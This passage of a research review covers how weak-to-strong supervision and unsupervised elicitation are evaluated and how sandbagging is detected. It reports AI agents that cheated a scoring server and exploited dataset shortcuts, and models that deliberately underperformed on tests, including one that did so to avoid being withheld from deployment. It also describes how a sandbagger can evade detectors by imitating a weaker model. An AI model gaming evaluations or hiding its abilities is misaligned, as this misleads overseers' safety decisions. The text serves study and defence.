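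The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and corrects the labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

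Testing only on a small, fast pair of models could also lead a researcher to discard methods that would work with larger ones. In this study, approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work with more capable models.

### What the agents' shortcuts teach about building item sets

Besides extracting test labels from the scoring server, the agents found ways to predict the right answers without using the teacher or the student's abilities. In the mathematics set, each problem came with several proposed solutions, and the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could mark that answer right and the others wrong. In the programming set, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that one model's style would not give the answer away. An agent grouped the solutions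 by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The researchers had tried to prevent such tricks, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a solver could not guess the answer from difficulty alone. But they had not balanced the programs written by each model. Item writers should balance right and wrong answers within every group that a solver could recognise, including groups defined by an answer's source, length or format. For the mathematics set, they could choose problems so that the most common answer is wrong half the time.

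Selecting questions that a strong model answers and a weak model fails can create new shortcuts, which are superficial patterns that predict the answers. Suppose the weak model tends to accept long solutions and reject short ones. The questions it fails will then mostly be long solutions that are wrong and short ones that are right. A student could do well on them by preferring short solutions, without understanding any. To check for this, researchers can train a simple classifier on features such as length, source and position. If it predicts the answers better than chance, the set has a shortcut.

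Two further controls test the training method. Researchers can train the strong student on random labels instead of the teacher's. If the PGR is just as high, the teacher contributed nothing. They can also train a very small model in place of the strong student. If it scores as well as the strong one, the method isn't drawing on the strong model's abilities.

A harder test from the same source won't necessarily reveal a shortcut. Wen and colleagues set aside more difficult mathematics and programming problems, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. The final test should therefore include items that other people built differently, and the solver should not see its score on them until the method is final.

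Picking the best of many runs creates another false gain. Some agents trained the student with many random seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation of models. If a student's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the gap between teacher and ceiling is ten points, the PGR varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 50 seeds will then on average appear about 0.22 better than a typical one, even if the method has not improved. Researchers should fix the number of seeds in advance and report the average.

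These precautions matter more as agents take on more of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that try to train a model out of one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Benchmarks chosen beforehand measure whether a fix works, so a shortcut in a benchmark could make a useless fix look effective.

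### Confident mistakes in the teacher's blind spots

A strong student model can score well on average and still make its worst mistakes where its weak teacher is least able to notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* by giving the student conflicting goals. The weak model taught the strong one to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal pushed it towards harmful or merely helpful ones. They then identified the replies that the student judged correctly when trained without the conflict but wrongly when trained with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that occurred on cases the strong model could judge correctly and the weak one couldn't.

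In every setting tested, the strong model made mistakes on cases that it knew and the weak model didn't. The score, which is the share of mistakes that fall on these cases, rose as the gap between the models grew. But a larger gap also produces more of these cases. If they make up 25% of the test at one gap and 40% at another, mistakes scattered at random would raise the score from 25% to 40%. The score should therefore be compared with the share of these cases in the test. Calling these mistakes deception is also misleading, because a model can make them without intending to deceive.

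Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, developed a related measure that doesn't require a ceiling model. Each test item has two replies, one of which people preferred. A model's confidence, C, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how strongly it favours the preferred reply, so a value below 0.5 is a mistake. For a chosen margin τ,

blind-spot score = (strong model's mistakes with C_strong < 0.5 − τ and |C_weak − 0.5| < τ) / (all the strong model's mistakes).

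With τ = 0.25, the measure counts mistakes where the strong model's confidence in the correct answer is below 0.25 and the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Student A in the earlier example makes 28 mistakes. If it is confidently wrong on seven of them while its teacher is unsure, its score is 7/28, or 0.25.

Osooli and colleagues trained both models either by having them imitate preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, and used two datasets about harmful replies.

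| Training of weak model → strong model | Score on PKU-SafeRLHF | Score on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation → imitation | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Imitation → reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning → imitation | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

On each dataset, the highest score came from a strong model trained by reinforcement learning, but the riskier kind of teacher varied by dataset. The researchers conclude that the teacher's training affects where the blind spots are. They tested only eight combinations, all with Llama models, and call the results exploratory.

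The score correlated strongly with the spread of the strong model's confidence (rank correlation 0.93), and the researchers suggest using that spread as an early warning. Part of the correlation follows from the score's definition, since a model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviation of the strong model's confidence was about 0.12 when both models learned by imitation and 0.30 when both learned by reinforcement. The very low score for imitation may therefore show only that the model was rarely confident, not that the teacher could spot its mistakes more easily. Choosing τ separately for each model, so that the same share of each model's answers counts as confident, would make the comparison fairer.

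A low blind-spot score doesn't rule out copied mistakes. If student B repeats its teacher's mistakes and the teacher was sure of every one, the student's score is 0, although the teacher would notice none of them. Breaking down the student's mistakes by whether the teacher was right, wrong or unsure would reveal both blind spots and copied mistakes. Reports should also give the number of mistakes, because a student that makes only four scores 0.5 if it is confidently wrong on two of them where the teacher is unsure.

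## Testing methods that use only easy labels or none

A weak teacher mislabels exactly the items that separate it from its stronger student. To avoid its mistakes, researchers can train the student only on items the teacher labels correctly, or use no outside labels, and then test the student on separating items. The first method tests easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard items after training only on easy ones. The second is unsupervised elicitation, which means getting accurate answers from a model without any labels from outside it.

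Both approaches assume that the strong model already has the ability and that training only needs to specify the task. As with weak labels, the experimenter can't use the answer key to choose the training items, so they have to estimate which items are easy from school grade or the overseer's confidence.

### Strong transfer from easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training questions a model gets from easy ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

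SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

The three terms measure accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training. If a model scores 50% untrained, 68% after easy training and 70% after hard training, the SGR is 90%. Like the recovery measure of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the SGR measures improvement over the untrained model's score.

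The researchers tested Llama 2 models on school science, college science and mathematics, general-knowledge puzzles and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In many experiments, the "training" was just eight or ten solved questions in the prompt. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the training questions were far easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third-grade science.

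Easy questions could even be better for training, because people label them more accurately. In one test, training on easy questions with 10% wrong labels worked better than training on hard ones with 20%.

Like PGR, SGR means little when the gap to be recovered is small. For the 13-billion-parameter model on college questions, SGR was 75%, but easy and hard training gave results within 0.4 points of each other, so the whole benefit of hard training was less than two points. Researchers should report the accuracies along with the ratio.

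### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a much less hopeful result. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using item response theory applied to published answers from over 4,000 models per benchmark, and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

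Training on one bin helped mainly on bins of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, models often did worse than before training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

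Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the definition of difficulty. What people find hard correlated only weakly and inconsistently with what models find hard. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. The hardest bin for models included a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving, while the easiest bin included a postgraduate question about depositing thin films. A set of questions that are easy for people therefore includes many that are hard for models, so training on it gives a model some practice at hard questions.

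This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with a model-based measure of difficulty. The training methods differed too. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions and retrained all of the parameters for five passes through a small bin. Such models have less left to elicit, and fine-tuning can damage abilities they already have. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning on worked answers.

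Reinforcement learning on easy problems can also work well. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of a benchmark's level-4 mathematics problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. But *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which trained student models with feedback from a stronger model, found that a varied mixture of problems generally worked better than either very easy or very hard ones.

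Training on the hardest bin may also teach some errors, because wrong answer keys tend to collect among the questions that models fail.

In an oversight experiment, the easy set should contain the items the overseer can label. If the overseer is a weak model, the items it labels correctly will mostly be easy for other models too, as in the study by Kordi and colleagues. A human overseer could also label some items that models find hard. An experiment with a weak model might therefore underestimate how well people's labels for items they find easy would transfer.

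### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with outside labels altogether. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of items and looks for labels that make sense together. It gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum over items of log P(label | item, all other labelled items)) − (number of contradictions).

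The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model would expect each item's label after seeing all the other items with their labels. Labels that follow a single familiar concept, such as "this solution is correct", predict one another well, but so do labels that are all "true". The count of contradictions is meant to exclude such uniform labels by applying simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right.

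The search for a high score goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try the consistent combinations and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

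The repair in step 3 matters because the score barely penalises contradictions. The researchers started with α = 50. At that value, the score drops by about 20 if the probability of one label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, while a contradiction between two items lowers it by only 2. Without the consistency rules, the algorithm nearly always gave every item the same label on one dataset.

The researchers then fine-tuned or prompted Llama models with the labels that ICM had found.

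| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (labels from individual people) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The blog posts come closest to a test on separating items. People were right only 60% of the time, and examples they had labelled did not bring out the model's full ability. ICM nearly matched the correct labels without any human help.

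Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 as an assistant. Another Anthropic model scored it about the same on average as a version trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. In a direct comparison of the reward models, which score replies during training, 5,000 human labels produced better results on average than ICM for Claude Sonnet 4.

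ICM can't discover an arbitrary preference. In one test, the correct choice between two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why such methods work when they do. It describes ICM, debate and related methods as searches for the answers that are jointly most probable according to the pretrained model. On this account, the search could return a false belief instead of the truth if that belief is common and consistent in the training text.

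### How high the bar was

Much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and one prompted with many correct labels. They then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. When they removed contradictions before each new round, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

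Matching the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels was therefore an undemanding test, at least with about 2,000 training items. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all. Larger training sets probably teach the model something new, which no method of elicitation can do. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM on the larger training set.

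They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness data, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. The result on common misconceptions has another problem, because the consistency rule used the true labels. It forced all the false answers to a question to share one label, so a model that labelled one of them correctly got the others right automatically.

### When truth isn't the most obvious pattern

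These tests were also easier for the methods because the training sets were roughly balanced, every item had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages one at a time.

The tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They covered prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. It attaches "Yes" and "No" to each claim and looks for a direction in the model's activity that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the two versions vary most. An easy-to-hard probe learned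 from labelled comparisons of numbers.

For the first challenge, the datasets contained a distracting feature unrelated to the right answer.

| Task | Distracting feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct maths solution | A professor endorses one answer | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| Choose the correct maths solution | One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
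| Choose the correct maths solution | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is accurate | Its political leaning | All methods except PCA ensembles followed the leaning more than accuracy |
| Judge whether a news comment is sexually explicit | Its toxicity | All except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as much or more |

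The prompts stated clearly which feature the model should judge. When the researchers asked about political leaning instead, every method correctly tracked political leaning. Most of the methods were apparently finding whichever feature stood out most to the model, regardless of the question.

### Unbalanced training sets

Suppose a company wants to detect malicious commands from an AI agent. Nearly all of its examples will be harmless, and it may not know whether any are malicious. CCS should work poorly here, because it subtracts the average activity separately for "Yes" and "No" answers. If every claim in the training set is true, "Yes" is always right and "No" is always wrong, so the subtraction also removes the difference between right and wrong.

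The results only partly fit this argument. On mathematics solutions, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all the training solutions were wrong, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, although by the same argument they should have failed.

Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, because it never used the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Performance was low even with balanced data. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges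 and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to distracting features such as length.

A method could also have scored well on the dataset by recognising which model wrote the steps, because a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. The scores for unsupervised probes are also slightly inflated. Training without labels doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "true", and the researchers chose the end that gave the higher AUROC.

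### Questions with no definite answer

The last challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

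G is the set of mathematics scores, P is the set of political opinion scores, and μ is the average of each set. The measure approaches 1 when all the opinions score near the mathematics average, and equals 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two averages are equal, 60% means the scores for opinions vary about 80% as widely as those for mathematics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the researchers admit was easy because the two kinds of text are so different. A probe did well when trained on correct labels, with a target halfway between true and false for opinions, so the model's internal activity contained enough information to make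 the distinction.

### Ensembles and combined methods

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for improvement. First, they combined up to 256 probes in an ensemble, because truth may be among the hundred or so most prominent features even if it isn't the most prominent. The probes voted, or the researchers gave more weight to those that did well on the easy labelled comparisons. The other idea was to train one probe on both the CCS objective and the easy labels. The unlabelled items would show which concepts matter in the task, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth.

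Neither idea worked reliably. PCA ensembles avoided the distraction of political leaning but not that of toxicity. Adding unlabelled data made the result worse on the unbalanced command data, where the combined probe stayed at or below 0.75 with the larger model, while easy labels alone gave 0.87. No ensemble or combined method solved overconfidence on opinions. EleutherAI also tried to make CCS more robust in 2023 and considered its experiments largely unsuccessful.

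The study didn't cover fine-tuning, ICM itself or training on a weak model's labels, so some of these may work better. It also didn't cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. But its main warning, that failures in real use could go unnoticed, applies to any method for tasks that nobody can label. Researchers therefore have to provoke such failures beforehand.

### Checks for a set of separating items

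Selecting separating items can unbalance the labels. Suppose the items are 1,000 proposed solutions, half of them correct, and the weak model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It misjudges 50 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones. If the strong model judges all 350 correctly, 86% of the separating items are wrong solutions, and a method that rejects everything scores 86%. Researchers should report accuracy separately for correct and wrong solutions, or use AUROC.

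The training set should have the balance of cases expected in real use. If 1% of real cases are malicious, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, so researchers should also test methods on a training set with no malicious cases.

Researchers can test whether a method follows truth or a more obvious feature, such as answer length, by dividing the test items by that feature. They could include 100 items where the longer answer is right and 100 where the shorter one is. A method that scores 85% on the first group and 55% on the second averages 70%, but the 30-point difference shows that length influences it. Researchers can also divide items by whether an authority endorses the right answer, or by whether the right answer fits a political view.

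The overseer's opinion is the most important feature to check. On easy items, the overseer's answer is the same as the true answer, so a model could fit the labels perfectly by learning to predict either one. On two-option separating items, the two answers always differ, so a model that learned to predict the overseer would score 100% on the easy items and 0% on the separating ones. Separating items are therefore a good test of whether easy labels have taught a model to be accurate or only to agree with the overseer.

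Researchers need to deliberately add items that have no definite answer, because a separating item by definition has an answer that the strong model finds. The added items should look like the others, or a method may learn to recognise them by their subject. Researchers could take mathematics problems from the same source and delete a number that the solution needs. They could then find the confidence level above which the method is right on 95% of the answerable items, and count the altered problems on which its confidence is also above that level. If there are many, an overseer can't rely on the method's confidence to decide which answers to trust.

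## Testing whether a model is failing on purpose

The experiments described so far assume that a model that fails an item could not have solved it. A sandbagging model breaks this assumption because it deliberately fails items it could solve. Evaluators worry about sandbagging mainly because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model hid its skill at hacking, developers could deploy it with too few safeguards.

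### Why failure alone proves nothing

Suppose a model fails 23 of 25 separating items that a strong model should solve. It could be a strong model that is sandbagging or a weaker model, since weaker models fail such items by definition. If both explanations predict the same answers, the answers can't be evidence for one over the other. *Propensities Please* (2026) makes the same point, describing sandbagging as underperformance relative to an ability that the evaluator may not know. Refusals make the problem harder because they can look like ignorance.

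The evaluator therefore needs other evidence, such as the pattern of right and wrong answers across easy and hard items, or the model's past results. The evaluator can also change the prompt or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and see whether the missing ability appears.

*Propensities Please* tests for sandbagging by changing the prompt. A model instructed to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests answers data-analysis questions under two conditions. In one, the questions come without comment. In the other, the prompt includes a note that the model has already answered ten correctly and that any model with more than ten correct answers will lose its capability for sabotage. A lower score with the note is evidence of sandbagging, because only the stakes have changed. The test would miss a model that hid its ability equally under both conditions.

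### Improbable patterns of answers

Person-fit measures how probable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given its estimated ability. In human testing, an improbable pattern can be a sign of cheating or careless answering. A common version, l_z, uses the item response model described earlier, which gives the chance P of a right answer on each item. The log-likelihood of a set of answers is the sum of ln P for each right answer and ln(1 − P) for each wrong one. Then

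l_z = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / (standard deviation of the log-likelihood).

The expected value is the sum of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) over all items. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of P(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]². An l_z near 0 means the pattern is about as probable as expected, and a large negative value means it is much less probable than expected.

Suppose a model's estimated ability gives it these chances on five items.

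| Chance of a right answer | Added to the log-likelihood if right | Added if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

The expected log-likelihood is −2.07 and the standard deviation is 1.26. If the model passes the three easiest items and fails the other two, the log-likelihood is −0.98, so l_z is (−0.98 + 2.07) / 1.26, or about 0.9. If it passes the three hardest and fails the two easiest, the log-likelihood is −9.16 and l_z is about −5.6. Both patterns give a score of three out of five, very close to the 2.95 expected from the model's ability, so the total alone would raise no suspicion.

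A model that hides its knowledge of one subject could produce the second pattern, for instance by failing simple questions about viruses while solving harder ones about chemistry. A model that deliberately fails every question above a certain difficulty would not produce it, because its results would look like a weaker model's.

Person-fit doesn't work on separating items alone if they are all about equally difficult. When a model has the same chance of answering every item correctly, the log-likelihood depends only on how many answers are right, not on which ones. Evaluators therefore need to add easier and harder items.

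A model can also produce an improbable pattern without failing on purpose. In the example, a wrong answer key on the easiest item would lower l_z from 0.9 to −1.5 for a model that otherwise answered as expected. One wrong key has less effect in a longer test, but a model that is truly weak in one subject could still look suspicious.

### A trial with safety prompts

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, which a model passes by refusing. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. In uniform sandbagging, this instruction applied to every prompt. In targeted sandbagging, it applied only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest, and in triggered sandbagging, it applied only to prompts containing a certain phrase.

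The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that had a 10% false-positive rate on 171 ordinary models. They worded the instruction in three ways.

| Type of sandbagging | Flagged, plain wording | Flagged, persona | Flagged, incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

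The person-fit test missed most uniform sandbagging because a model that is more cautious everywhere resembles an ordinary model with a different ability. The researchers therefore added an ability-shift check, which compares a model's ability on a new 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units on the ability scale, while the other types of sandbagging moved it by about 0.3. The check flagged 84% of uniform runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type.

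These rates come from about ten runs per combination. Using both tests also gives an honest model two chances to be wrongly flagged, so the combined false-positive rate is at least 10%. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and the tests catch 95% of sandbaggers with 10% false positives. They would flag about 11 models in every 100, and only about one of those would be a sandbagger, so a flag justifies further investigation but doesn't show that a model is sandbagging.

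The experiment did not cover capability questions, such as those about science or programming, so it is also unclear whether the method would work on them. It counted refusals as right answers, so the extra caution raised the models' measured ability, whereas a model hiding a dangerous skill would lower its own. The experiment also relied on instructions in the prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a scheming model might vary its answers in ways that are harder to catch.

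The ability-shift check needs an honest earlier result, which doesn't exist for a model that has sandbagged since its first test. The check also can't identify the cause of a shift, which may be that the provider replaced the model. Comparing individual answers with earlier ones can help identify a replacement. With 500 items per model, this comparison correctly matched 13 of 14 retested models to their earlier answers. But a model can match its earlier answers even if those were dishonest.

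### Scores below chance

Clinicians test for feigned impairment by looking for scores worse than guessing would produce. The test is strongest when each question has two options, as in most clinical versions. Someone who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all of 20 two-option questions wrong, but a 12% chance if each question has ten options. People who feign impairment rarely score below chance, so a score at or above chance doesn't show that someone is honest.

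*Below-Chance Blindness*, from April 2026, reports a test in which the researcher told three small models to underperform deliberately on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would score 10% on average, and no model scored below 15.6% in any subject.

When told to do badly, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini still gave their original answers on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B changed its answers, but it chose option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was right. On physics questions where E was right, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

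The signature is missing even though small models can avoid right answers. When they were told to pick the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. They apparently didn't take "deliberately underperform" to mean finding the right answer and choosing another, though more capable models might.

A follow-up paper, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), examines answer positions instead. Cacioli rotated the options so that each moved to a new letter. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose E on 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after it. After the rotation, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

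An evaluator can measure this concentration with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −(sum over options of p ln p) / ln(number of options),

where p is the share of answers that go to each option. It is 1 if the model uses all the options equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.97 with honest answers to 0.68 with the instruction to underperform.

The measure takes little compute and needs only the model's answers, but so far it has worked on only one model. Cacioli doesn't know how often honest models would show the same drop. A planned test on individual questions was also inconclusive, because the model kept the same letter after rotation on only 37% of them, below the 50% threshold set in advance. A model that chose wrong answers by their content would not show this pattern.

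Separating items are a poor choice for a below-chance test. The weak model often fails them because it mistakes a wrong option for the correct one, so it could score 0% without failing on purpose on a set where guessing would score 25%. The test needs questions chosen without looking at the models' answers, and it helps to compare the suspected model with several honest models as well as with chance.

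### Adding noise to the model

An evaluator who can alter a model's weights can use this access to look for hidden ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to the weights and tested the model again. Noise should make an honest model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the ability, so the score can rise.

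The researchers tried about 100 noise levels with each of five sets of random numbers, and calculated

improvement ratio = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise).

The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models trying to answer correctly and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed to answer wrongly. A simple classifier using only this ratio identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy on models it wasn't trained on.

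In a more realistic case, Mistral Large was told in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, but it was not told to underperform. It solved only 67% of 30 grade-school problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive.

A high ratio can come from guessing rather than a recovered ability. Suppose a model avoids the right answers and scores 5% on four-option questions. If noise destroyed all its knowledge and left it guessing, it would score 25%, a ratio of 5. Evaluators should therefore check that the new score is well above chance. Guessing can't explain the gains on grade-school mathematics, where the models wrote their own answers and guesses rarely succeed. The ratio also uses the best of about 500 results, which probably explains why some honest models had ratios slightly above 1.

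### Later attempts to recover hidden ability

Noise has worked less well when training, rather than the prompt, makes a model underperform. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on both kinds of model in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. Some of the models were password-locked, meaning they underperform unless the prompt contains a certain phrase.

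The researchers also introduced a method based on attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They measured how strongly the activity of these heads varied together when a model answered honestly and when it sandbagged. Within groups of heads that normally work together, the connections were weaker when the model sandbagged in all 16 comparisons. The method trains small adjustments to the heads that lose the most connections and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

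| Method | Mistral-24B, told to underperform | Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | Password-locked Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 33.0% | 56.5% | 15.6% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 73.0% | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers | 68.1% | 63.6% | 28.2% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 71.4% | 70.3% | 52.3% |

The first two models answered questions from MMLU and scored 24.3% and 27.3% before any intervention. Solved examples in the prompt worked best for Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B perform worse. Adjusting attention heads was the most consistent method, although solved examples did better on the password-locked model in the table. So if an evaluator tries one method and sees no improvement, they have learned little about whether the model lacks the ability.

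### The auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The task is harder for investigators who don't know, as shown by an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute that Taylor and colleagues described in December 2025. Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many of the tests, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were decoys that weren't sandbagging, though two of them had harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

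The investigators saw results for reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. They could compare each model with a small model they knew to be honest. They had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. After each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
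|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

They scored one out of five and then two out of five, both below the 2.5 that coin flips would average. In their first report, they called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". The estimates are probably exaggerated, because winning required estimates of at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each honest model.

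Yew was a copy of the small honest model, padded to look larger. The investigators expected a larger model to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Cedar went undetected at first because it imitated a weaker model. Its transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and special prompts raised its scores less than they raised the scores of some honest models. Person-fit analysis would probably have missed it too, since a good imitation also reproduces the weaker model's pattern of successes and failures.

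The researchers tried ten methods in all, some of them only after the game.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying prompts that might raise scores | Honest models often gained as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in case it gave itself away | No use |
| Deception probes, which look for signs of lying | Correct on Cedar, with false alarms on honest models |
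| Sandbagging probes, trained on deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Small and inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into interpretable features | Some suspicious features, but hard to interpret |
| Training on a correct solution from the same test | Restored full performance, but also improved some honest models |
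| Training on a solution from another test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |

The deception probes would have led to better estimates than the investigators gave in the first phase. The probes pointed clearly to Cedar, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they were detecting deception or something else, and double negatives also triggered the probes. Adding noise gave an average improvement ratio of 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where it wasn't. The same researchers had typically seen a ratio of about 2 on models instructed to sandbag.

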